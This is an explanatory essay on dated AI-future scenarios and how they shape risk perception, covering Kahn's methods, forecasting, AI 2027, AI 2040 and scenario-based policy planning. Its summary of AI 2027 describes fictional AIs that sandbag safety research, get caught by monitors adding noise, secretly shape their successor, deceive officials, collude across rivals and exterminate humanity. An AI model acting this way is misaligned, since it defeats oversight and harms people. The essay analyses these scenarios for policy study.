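# Narrative scenarios of AI futures and their influence on risk perception and security policy

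## What is a narrative scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with causes and consequences. A dated narrative scenario does this as a story whose events fall in particular months or years. Since 2025 officials, investors and the public have read such stories about artificial intelligence. The best known, AI 2027, is a month-by-month account of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Military planners had been writing similar stories about nuclear war since the 1950s.

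The AI stories often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them.

Readers can judge a scenario by its accuracy, its usefulness for planning, or its effect on the people who read it. These judgments can differ, because a scenario can prompt a sensible precaution or frighten readers into a bad policy whether or not it turns out to be accurate.

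### The same events in four forms

Here is an invented example of a dated AI scenario:

> In March 2029 an American AI company tells the White House that its newest model can do the work of its whole research staff. In May a foreign intelligence service steals a copy. In August the president puts the company's data centres under military guard, and in September both governments walk out of talks in Geneva on limiting such systems.

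Suppose an author publishes a scenario in which an AI model is so valuable that thieves steal it, the theft brings in the army, and the army's involvement harms diplomacy between two governments. The author is claiming that each event could lead to the next. The scenario fails if any of these links does not hold. For example, the company might already have had such a valuable model under guard, or the theft might push the two governments to negotiate. But the author has given no probability, so even if none of the events happens, that does not refute the claim that they could have happened this way.

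A forecast is a claim about the future with a stated or implied probability, which someone can later score. A forecaster would take one event from the story, leave out the other events and the reasons, and define it precisely: "There is a 15 per cent chance that, before 1 January 2030, the US government will publicly accuse a foreign state of stealing an AI model from an American company." The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. This forecast scores 0.0225 if no accusation comes and 0.7225 if one does. A single result proves little, since events with a 15 per cent chance do happen. But if about half of the forecaster's "15 per cent" events happen over many such claims, the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

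A forecast can also fail because its number has no basis. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) give the example of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on fictional scenarios in security planning. Yudkowsky once put a 90 per cent chance on human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, and later called this statement "complete gibberish".

A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Its organiser might hand the players a card: "It is 7 a.m. on 14 May 2029. The company reported the theft last night. Two agencies blame the same foreign service and a third is unsure. The president wants options by noon." The organiser claims only that decision-makers could face such a situation. Montgomery and Nelson cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, in which the players faced hospitals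 with no spare capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities. Those weaknesses were real, however unlikely the attack was. An exercise fails if only one response makes sense, or if the players leave convinced that the crisis will happen. In *Scenario Designs*, DeLeon (1973) drew on his work writing scenarios for political-military games. He treated a game scenario as a kind of model whose designer has to decide its boundaries and what data to use.

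A novelist might begin, "Nobody had told the guard what was in the building, only that from tonight he could shoot to keep people out of it." The novelist is claiming that a person might feel and act like this, and succeeds if the reader keeps reading. The novel can still be a poor guide to policy, because a good plot does not need realistic causes. David Benson, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, complains in The Strategy Bridge's *AI in Fiction and the Future of War* that stories rarely show how anyone develops an AI, so programs seem to go from lines of code to sentience in moments. He also thinks great storytellers lead strategists to confuse stories with strategies and predictions.

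A dated narrative scenario is especially easy to mistake for a forecast. It may be meant only to show what could happen, but it includes dates, as a forecast would, and the kind of detail found in a novel. People tend to judge a detailed story more probable than the bare events in it (the conjunction fallacy).

### Predictions, hopes and sets

Taken together, definitions in the planning literature describe a scenario as a plausible story about the future of the world outside the planner's control, one of a set of meaningfully different alternatives. This description comes from *Defining scenario*, for which Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected 405 statements beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", kept the 77 that really defined the word, and counted the words they used. The definitions overlapped a good deal, even though planners have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what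 a scenario is.

A story published alone is not quite a scenario by that last condition, but the condition is the least prominent part of the composite. Words about sets and alternatives made up 21 per cent of the vocabulary that Spaniol and Rowland analysed, compared with 45 per cent for words about the future and outside forces. Spaniol and Rowland also drew mainly on one school of planning, which values plausibility, while other schools work with probable or preferred futures. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, trace such differences to whether the planner is asking what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target.

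A predictive scenario is one that its authors offer as their best guess at what will happen, even if they don't think it likely. The invented story above could be the most probable path of its length and detail and still have a chance well below 1 per cent, because so many other paths are possible. It would therefore be unreasonable to count it a failure because the theft came in July. A fairer test is whether the main developments came in roughly the order, at roughly the time and for the reasons given, and whether the authors did better than others guessing at the same date.

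A normative scenario shows what its authors think should happen. In a normative version of the story, the two governments might meet in Geneva in June and agree to inspect each other's data centres. If they never meet, that does not make the scenario wrong, because its authors were recommending the meeting, not predicting it. The scenario fails if no real government could have taken the steps described, or if it leaves out their drawbacks. *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, from the Hudson Institute, a think tank founded by the American strategist Herman Kahn, explains that the writer fixes an end point, such as world government or total arms control, and asks what sequence of events might lead there.

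The Hudson text also counts end points to be avoided as normative, so a warning of catastrophe and a plan for peace would both qualify. Van Notten and colleagues (2003) separate two questions that this usage combines: whether a scenario includes norms, and whether its writers work forward from the present or backward from a chosen end. Planners call working backward "backcasting," and a writer can backcast from a disaster without recommending it.

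A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that planners use together to test a plan, without treating any of them as a prediction. A ministry might put the theft story beside one in which AI progress stalls in 2028 and another in which five countries reach the same level within months of each other, then ask whether its export controls make sense in all three. The set is useful if it helps the ministry find a future in which its plan would fail, even if nothing like any of the stories ever happens. It fails if the stories are variations on one idea or if readers pick a favourite. Montgomery and Nelson report that decision-makers often fix on one scenario even when they have several.

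In *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, written for the RAND Corporation, DeWeerd (1973) found a related fault in defence research. The client usually named a crisis or a war, and the writer supplied a scenario for it. A client with only one scenario could do little except accept or reject it. DeWeerd wanted writers to reverse the process by building several alternative future contexts first and then drawing a range of scenarios from them.

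### Herman Kahn and the unthinkable

The word "scenario" came to planners from the theatre by way of Hollywood, where it was the older term for a screenplay. Kahn joined RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten named Kahn's hypothetical stories "scenarios" because he thought "screenplay" was not dignified enough. Kahn apparently liked the word because it emphasized creating a story or myth more than forecasting.

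In the 1950s, RAND's civilian analysts argued that the atomic bomb had made military experience a poor guide to the next war. But *The view from outer space* points out that the analysts had no data either, because nobody had fought such a war. RAND therefore had a particular need for stories. One analyst admitted that designing a war game was "more akin to writing an historical novel than proving an algebraic theorem".

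Scenarios served as substitutes for missing real cases, and Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes them as artificial "case histories". In its method, the writer starts from a reasonable version of the present and moves step by step towards the situation under study, such as the growth of a local conflict into a general war. The writer also looks for branch points, the events or decisions that could lead to different endings, and analysts can then explore the branches one at a time. This level of detail forces them to deal with matters they could skip in an abstract discussion, including how political, military and psychological factors affect each other. *The Use of Scenarios* acknowledges that a scenario may be of little or no help with the possibilities it leaves out.

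Some critics thought the stories were so far from reality that they were dangerous. The Hudson Institute replied that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that critics should fault particular scenarios rather than the method. This is a fair reply, but an author cannot control how readers use a story. Kahn himself did not keep scenarios and predictions separate. He published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967, and SF Encyclopedia's *Kahn, Herman* rates the predictions in his books as about as accurate as those of science fiction.

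Kahn became famous for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which grew out of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*. In the book, he estimated casualties and described how survivors would live. According to Farsight, he proposed labelling food by its level of contamination and giving the most contaminated food to the elderly, because they would die of something else before they developed cancer.

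*In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962) answered the many critics who objected that nobody should have written such a book at all. Kahn first argued that the trade in girls for brothels in Victorian England had lasted as long as it did partly because respectable people could not talk about it. He allowed that it is often wise not to think about an evil if thought cannot reduce it, but not when the reluctance brings the danger nearer. Some critics said that dispassionate analysis made planners callous. He replied that we do not show a surgeon pictures of the patient's children during the operation. Others held that calculation was useless where leaders might act irrationally. Kahn answered that an engineer can design a safety system for an asylum by taking the inmates' irrationality into account. He also wanted the debate held in public, since laymen in a democracy must decide when experts disagree,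 though he admitted that he was not certain about this.

A review of Kahn's collected writings by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, records that critics thought discussing a nuclear exchange might make one more likely. Kahn disagreed, holding that educating people about the effects of nuclear war did more to prevent it. His analogies do not answer this charge, because a surgeon who describes a tumour does not make it grow, but a rival government can read a war scenario and prepare accordingly. Kahn did see part of the problem, and warned that people who assume the worst is inevitable slide into defeatism or into pressure for preventive war.

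### Fiction on commission

Kahn's method nearly died out in the military before the 1970s because it was so complex to carry out, according to Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*. Some armed forces later turned to professional storytellers. The Canadian military, for instance, hired the novelist Karl Schroeder to write *Crisis in Zefra*, about peacekeepers in an imaginary African city-state who use technology that was then in development.

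The best-known work of this kind is *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a commercial thriller in which P. W. Singer, a writer on the future of war, and August Cole, a former defence reporter, imagined a Chinese attack on the United States and the occupation of Hawaii. They used technology that existed or was in development, including a lobster-shaped robot modelled on one from a university laboratory. They coined the terms "fictional intelligence" and "useful fiction" for fiction based on researched trends and written to inform military or security planners. According to The Story's *Want to predict the wars of tomorrow?*, they then founded a company, Useful Fiction, whose clients have included NATO and the Australian Defence Force.

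Several governments have run their own scenario programmes. France set up its Red Team of science fiction writers in 2019 to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. For its 75th anniversary, NATO published *NATO 2099*, a graphic novel that editors assembled from contributions by 34 writers. Florence Gaub, who coordinated it at the NATO Defense College, told The Parliament, a magazine on European politics, that it was about the future "that people are not looking at", not necessarily the likely one. She considers it significant that many of the writers independently imagined conflict at sea. It may be, but writers who follow the same news and read the same novels would converge anyway, so their agreement is better evidence of what writers are thinking about than of where the next war will start.

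Fictional intelligence keeps Kahn's invented sequence of events and adds characters and suspense, mainly so that busy officers will read it. Cole insists on realistic technology and behaviour, partly because an author who makes things up wants to be believed. This realism helps hold a reader, but it also makes an unlikely plot harder to recognise as unlikely. Cole told The Story that he would not suggest building a national security strategy on a novel, but recommended fiction for showing people what the world would look like if a strategy succeeded. According to The Story, it may take decades to learn whether *Ghost Fleet* made any general wiser.

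### How likely, and how bad?

All these forms reflect a disagreement about how to reason when nobody knows the odds. In the usual method, which the sociologist Lee Clarke calls probabilistic thinking, planners estimate how likely each possible outcome is, multiply that probability by the harm the outcome would cause, and spend their money where the expected loss is largest. Possibilistic thinking instead means considering how bad an event would be and what would follow. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) objects to treating probabilistic thinking as the only rational approach.

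In Chicago Distribution Center's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, Clarke observes that airline passengers know a crash is extremely unlikely and also know what happens if the plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He finds it reasonable to worry about both. He adds that people buy life insurance even though they will probably not die today. The insurance example proves less than he wants, because insurers know death rates very well and set their prices by them. It shows that a small chance of a severe loss can justify preparation, but not how to prepare when the chance is unknown.

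Unknown odds are harder to deal with than known ones, and they are the kind that matters for AI. Hudson Institute contrasts fair dice or a horse race, where an observer can work out or sense reasonable odds, with unexplored territory, where the observer may not know how many dice are in play, which horses are running, or even what counts as winning. Clarke's later article *Possibilistic thinking* makes a similar point about large disasters, for which past events don't provide a meaningful distribution to calculate from.

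Suppose an AI accident could kill a million people, and one expert puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year on the first estimate and 10 on the second. If the available evidence favours neither expert, calculating the expected loss does not settle how large the risk is.

Montgomery and Nelson give further reasons why security planners switch to possibilistic thinking. People round very small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of September 2001, for example, American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought the plot highly unlikely. Probabilistic methods also require planners to know the possible outcomes in advance, which draws attention to familiar problems. When officials must decide without good numbers, they use mental shortcuts and treat the result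 as an estimate. Montgomery and Nelson consider the probabilities nearly impossible to calculate for conflict involving AI.

A planner who reads the theft story possibilistically can set the odds aside at first and ask who would discover the theft, who could warn other companies, and which official would have the authority to act that night. The answers are useful whether the chance of theft is 2 per cent or 20. The odds matter again when someone has to decide how much to spend, because money spent on guarding AI models can't go to hospitals or power grids. Clarke's definition of possibilistic thinking allows for this, since it puts consequences first without ignoring how likely they are. Officials have not always taken likelihood into account. Montgomery and Nelson cite the "one percent doctrine", under which American leaders treated a 1 per cent chance of a threat as a certainty, and which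 fed the alarm over Iraq's weapons programmes.

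## How is a dated AI scenario written?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a predictive scenario that starts in mid-2025 and ends around 2030, either with the death of nearly everyone or with a world government under American control. Its authors, who published it online on 3 April 2025, say they aimed for accuracy. In the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the story, they also say that they hope the scenario does not come true and that they were not trying to bring it about by predicting it.

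Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, posted a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. It anticipated $100 million training runs and US export controls on AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him as a researcher a year later, he left in a public dispute in 2024, and he then founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*. Of his co-authors, Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme, Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety and founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the others' draft to make it engaging.

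The 2021 post is the authors' best evidence that this kind of writing can work, but it is a single case, and they concede that it got many things wrong. It is also well known because its predictions turned out well, and few people remember the inaccurate scenarios from 2021.

### Drafting the story

The authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. This is close to the step-by-step method the Hudson Institute described for war scenarios in Kahn's time.

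AI Futures Project did not choose the first ending of its scenario in advance. The writers asked what would happen next, and the result was a catastrophe. They then wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises, which they say was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The two endings therefore don't have equal standing as predictions, since the second came partly from asking how things could still go well.

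About 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. An exercise can reveal a move the writers had overlooked, such as a president seizing a company's data centres, but 25 exercises can't show how likely a real president would be to do it.

AI 2027 takes many of its numbers from five research supplements, which cover computing power, the date at which AI automates coding, the speed of progress after that, the goals AIs might develop, and security. In March 2027, for instance, the scenario's leading company runs 200,000 copies of its newest model. This figure assumes that the model has about 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that the company uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run it, and that each copy thinks at 30 times human speed. Readers who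 find the figure absurd can therefore point to the assumption they think is wrong.

Other details have much less support. In the scenario, the US Defense Department hires the company in late 2026 through a particular kind of contract. The authors chose that contract because they wanted to be specific, and they say in a note that they are "not at all confident" it is the most likely arrangement.

### From automated research to a vote

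The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds AI models that are especially good at AI research, because a company that automates its own research can build the next model sooner. The story measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 with a model called Agent-1, 3 in January 2027 with Agent-2, 4 in March with Agent-3, and about 50 in September with Agent-4.

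In the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Its leaders start to merge their companies' research and plan to steal an American model that would speed it up. In February 2027 they copy Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese AI company, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By the autumn DeepCent is only two months behind its American rival, OpenBrain, so any pause at OpenBrain could give China the lead.

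Signs then appear that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a few areas the developers could not tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 helps OpenBrain design its successor and tries to make that successor serve Agent-4. Older models that monitor Agent-4 find that it does better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as though it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. In October a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

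The scenario branches here. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to its own design. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials, and the president rejects China's offer of a pause because America is winning. Each country's AIs then urge it to build up arms against the other. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries switch to a jointly designed successor, which secretly serves the AIs. In mid-2030 this successor decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

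In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds weaker models that reason in English, so that people can read what they are planning. To make up the lost ground, the president moves most of the computing power of five rival American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. A superintelligence that seems to be aligned follows in April 2028. The American and Chinese AIs still make a secret bargain, but the American one reports it to the White House. Around 2030, a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government. Most people live well, but a very small group controls the AIs. AI 2027 does not recommend this ending either.

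The authors consider parts of this chain weak. They think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case there would be no memo, no vote and no branch. In the story, the AIs come to value resources and other things useful for almost any purpose as ends in themselves. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalls giving this perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance, and says that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

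### The most likely year and the median

When the authors published the story, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI but not their median year. They added a note to say so in November 2025. The most likely value is the mode of a distribution, and the median is the point with half the probability on either side of it. The two separate when a distribution has a long tail on one side. Forecasts of AGI usually have one, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive decades from now. Here is an invented forecast made in 2025:

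| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031 | 8% | 70% |
| Later, or never | 30% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. A forecaster who believed these numbers could call 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still give a 75 per cent chance that it would not arrive by the end of that year.

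Writing a scenario one step at a time can shorten its timeline further. Suppose a plot has six steps, and each has a 60 per cent chance of taking two months and a 40 per cent chance of taking eight. A writer who always picks the likeliest next step gives each one two months, so the story lasts a year. This is the most probable single sequence, but it has less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The most likely number of eight-month steps is two, which would make the story last two years.

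It is hard to say how much this affected AI 2027, because the authors also used models to set the pace. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their median guess is roughly the pace shown for 2027, when AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. They think progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the leap that takes a year in the story could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. According to the same appendix, the events through 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the authors had to estimate how much AI would speed up its own development.

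### Revisions and grades

During 2025 the authors moved their dates later. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Some readers thought the story had been postponed, and the authors published a clarification. In April 2026 AI Futures Project moved the dates earlier, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved them slightly earlier again. In November 2026 AI Futures Project headed its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

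In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a pace score, where 1 meant that events were matching the scenario's speed and 0.5 meant that they were moving half as fast. Overall, they estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

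The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The story predicted that by mid-2025 AI models would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. Their score rose from 72 per cent to 74.5, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The story also predicted that the company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June, but it did so in October.

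The total also depends on how the authors averaged these results. They first averaged within categories such as revenue or computing power, which gave an overall pace of 58 to 66 per cent. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and most of those were on pace. To their credit, the authors chose the lower figure and explained that they thought computing power was a poor guide to how capable AI had become.

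*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favourable. It found that nearly everything the story placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September, about a month late. Since the story was then less than six months old, that delay implies progress at roughly 83 per cent of the predicted pace. The reviewer added that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

If events moved at 65 per cent of the story's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they estimated that the transition would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

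A pace score measures how fast the world is moving along a scenario's path, so it does not show where the world has left that path. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already found one such difference. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now estimated that the gap between the top American companies was zero to two months. This matters because the plot depends on one committee at one company deciding for everybody. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant published in January 2026, two strong American rivals enter 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain.

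The grades also cover only the opening of the scenario. Its 2025 predictions included clumsy AI agents, bigger data centres and better coding tools, all of which many people expected. A high score on those is weak evidence of whether a government will steal a model or a committee will ignore a warning.

### What the numbers can support

The strongest technical objections concern the part of the scenario where the AI research multiplier rises rapidly. A blog post on Second Thoughts pointed out that the overall grade hides a score of only 17 per cent for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research. The evidence on uplift is poor. METR, which tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed its technical staff, and their median answer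 was that AI doubled their coding speed.

One of the authors replied that the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. They had not known about METR's trial when they wrote the story. On the project's site, AI Futures Project adds that uplift did grow during 2025 and that the grade is "arguably" too harsh. The reply is fair about the rate of growth. But in the story each model helps build the next, so if the first one helps less than the authors thought, everything after it comes later.

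Critics also object that the timeline model is too sensitive to its assumptions. The model relies heavily on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the longest task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Suppose the horizon is one hour today and an AI needs a horizon of about 1,000 hours to replace a human coder. The horizon must then double about ten times, which takes 70 months if each doubling takes seven months, but 40 months if each takes four.

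If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 46 months. No number of doublings takes more than 70 months, because the series 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … adds up to 70. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within six years, and the forecast date depends little on whether a coder needs a horizon of 1,000 hours or a million. After three doublings, the steady curve and the accelerating one are only two months apart, so a forecaster cannot tell from early data which to use.

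The authors have run into this problem. They had circulated a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 66 per cent of the story's pace when measured against that graph, but at 104 per cent when measured against a corrected path from the same model. In December 2025 they built a new model. Under the old model, the time horizon must reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026 for the world to be keeping up with AI 2027. Under a path that the authors constructed in the new model, it must reach about a year.

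In the August 2026 update, AI Futures Project added estimates of uplift and revenue so that the forecast would not rest on time horizons alone. This should make it less fragile, but the result still depends partly on how the model is built. In the model, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100 per cent. With a ceiling of exactly 100 per cent, humans would always remain better at something, which AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. That may well be right, but it means that the model will reach full automation as long as its inputs keep growing, and the data affect only the date.

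In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that attackers in the story gain new technology while defenders do not. The race ending gives him some support, since by 2029 its world has cured most diseases, yet a year later a dozen engineered germs infect almost everyone unnoticed. Part of the explanation is that by then one AI designs the medicines, runs the factories and advises the governments, so nobody is left to build an independent defence. The scenario also cites research suggesting that better AI will eventually favour defenders in cyberspace. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest for 2027 and 2028, when other companies and governments could still be using their own AI to protect themselves. Such defence is easier to imagine now than it was in April 2025 if several companies really are within two months of each other.

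Writers can use models to check whether a company would have enough chips to run the AIs that the plot needs, and to give some reason for putting an event in 2027 instead of 2035. Models don't help with the theft, the leak or the vote. No data exist on how presidents treat a company that has built AGI, just as RAND's analysts had no nuclear wars to study. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. But they give figures for invented events too, such as OpenBrain's net approval rating of minus 35 per cent in July 2027, and a reader who skips the notes could easily think that somebody had calculated it.

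### A story about what should happen

On 9 July 2026 the project published a second long scenario, this time a normative one. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

*Plan A* begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, and the main change is how the American government behaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that the scenario simply stipulates that America is wise and far-sighted. Everyone else has to act believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit. Much as in *AI 2027*, China is behind and afraid of losing, so an enforced tie suits it. The American president proposes the deal in *Plan A*, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027* the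 president refuses China's offer of a pause.

The authors also had to change their minds about how much inspection governments would accept. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, talks fail in December 2027 because neither side believes that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty. In Plan A, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres too big to hide, then move them to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can enter. The project estimates that these searches would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

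The remaining 1.5 per cent helps to explain the date. Alexander assumes that China hides that share and uses it to train a dangerous military AI. The project calculates that this AI would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. The deal could also collapse, as arms control treaties have done, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too small to find. The authors therefore want to use the time the deal provides, not simply extend it. The schedule depends on the estimate of hidden chips, and if inspectors missed 5 per cent instead of 1.5, the safe period would presumably be shorter.

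The plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* requires companies to make all their AI research public and lets dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders, whereas AI 2027 had a single company working in secret. The group presents the plan as a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable when someone tries to write down, in plausible detail, how they would succeed.

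By that test, the politics in AI 2027 seem underdeveloped. Csaba Tóth, a reader who admired the scenario, commented that it assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. He also asked why the American government does not take over the AI companies, which would be popular and arguably within its legal power. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the president does something close to that.

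Like any normative scenario, Plan A will not have been wrong if 2029 passes without an agreement. But it also predicts what would follow if governments adopted the plan, such as how much computing power a cheating country could hide. Nobody can score those predictions unless something like the deal takes place. Its claim that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 can be checked only if there is no deal. Even then, 2030 would be a poor target for scoring. Plan A uses that year because the story needed a date, and it actually estimates that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

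## How can scenarios help a government prepare?

A government can work out what it would do if superintelligence arrived in 2030 without knowing whether it will. It can also ask whether its current plans would still make sense if AI progress stalled. A set of scenarios lets officials ask both questions about the same plan.

Governments often fail to prepare for things they could see coming. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They say these leaders mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take, and had to remake their strategies while events were under way. This criticism is easier to make in hindsight, because officials can always see forces that might lead in many directions. But the criticism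 is about their plans, which officials can test before they need them.

### One policy in three futures

Suppose a labour ministry has a fixed budget to help workers adjust to AI by 2030. It starts by choosing the uncertainties that matter most to the policy, such as how much office work AI will be able to do. The ageing of the workforce also matters a great deal, but the ministry leaves it off the list because it is easy to predict.

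The ministry then writes three contrasting scenarios. In the fast scenario, AI replaces a large share of office workers within two years. In the steady scenario, AI changes most office jobs but removes few of them. In the stalled scenario, AI progress slows, investors lose money, and companies stop hiring for a while.

None of these futures should include anything the ministry might do itself. If a scenario already contains a successful retraining scheme, it can't show whether the ministry needs one. The first set of British AI scenarios, in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, left out government interventions for this reason. As a result, all of its futures are difficult, and a reader who does not know why could mistake their pessimism for a forecast.

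Next, the ministry runs the same policies through each future. Policy P is a large scheme to pay and retrain office workers who lose their jobs. Policy R spends the money on teaching people to use the AI tools that already exist. Policy Q sets up a small retraining scheme that can grow quickly and spends the rest on teaching. Officials score how well each policy would serve workers, from 0 to 10:

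| Policy | Fast | Steady | Stalled | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: large retraining scheme | 10 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Q: small scheme that can grow | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| R: teaching people to use AI | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score of any policy in that future. If AI stalls, R scores 9 and P scores 0, so a ministry that chose P has a regret of 9. Q's regrets in the three futures are 4, 0 and 4. Q is never the best choice by much, but its largest regret is smaller than that of any other policy. Planners would call it robust because it does tolerably well in every future.

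An official who had read only a story about the fast future would choose P, probably without having thought about how likely the other futures are. P would be reasonable for someone who thought the fast future more likely than not, since on these scores P can have a higher average than Q only if the chance of the fast future is above 50 per cent.

The ministry should also ask why a policy fails. P scores 0 in the stalled future because it commits the money to helping people who never lose their jobs to AI. The ministry could rewrite P so that it releases most of the money only if AI starts to replace office workers, which would make it much like Q.

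For that to work, the ministry has to name the early signs that would lead it to release the money. A fall in vacancies for office jobs is a poor sign, because companies also stop hiring in the stalled future. A better sign would be a fall in vacancies at companies that are growing and spending more on AI. The ministry should choose its signs in advance, since people can easily find evidence afterwards for whichever future they have come to expect.

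The scores are guesses, and officials who want a particular policy can guess in its favour. The choice of futures matters at least as much. If the ministry leaves out the stalled future, P's largest regret drops from 9 to 4, the same as Q's. P then looks as safe as Q, although the policy and the remaining scores are unchanged.

### The British scenarios

The British government published its current set of scenarios in June 2026, in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office drafted the earlier set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. Its analysts removed the ones that made no sense, and experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty. The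 other five are how capable AI is, how widely companies and countries share in it, how secure it is, how much people use it, and how far governments cooperate.

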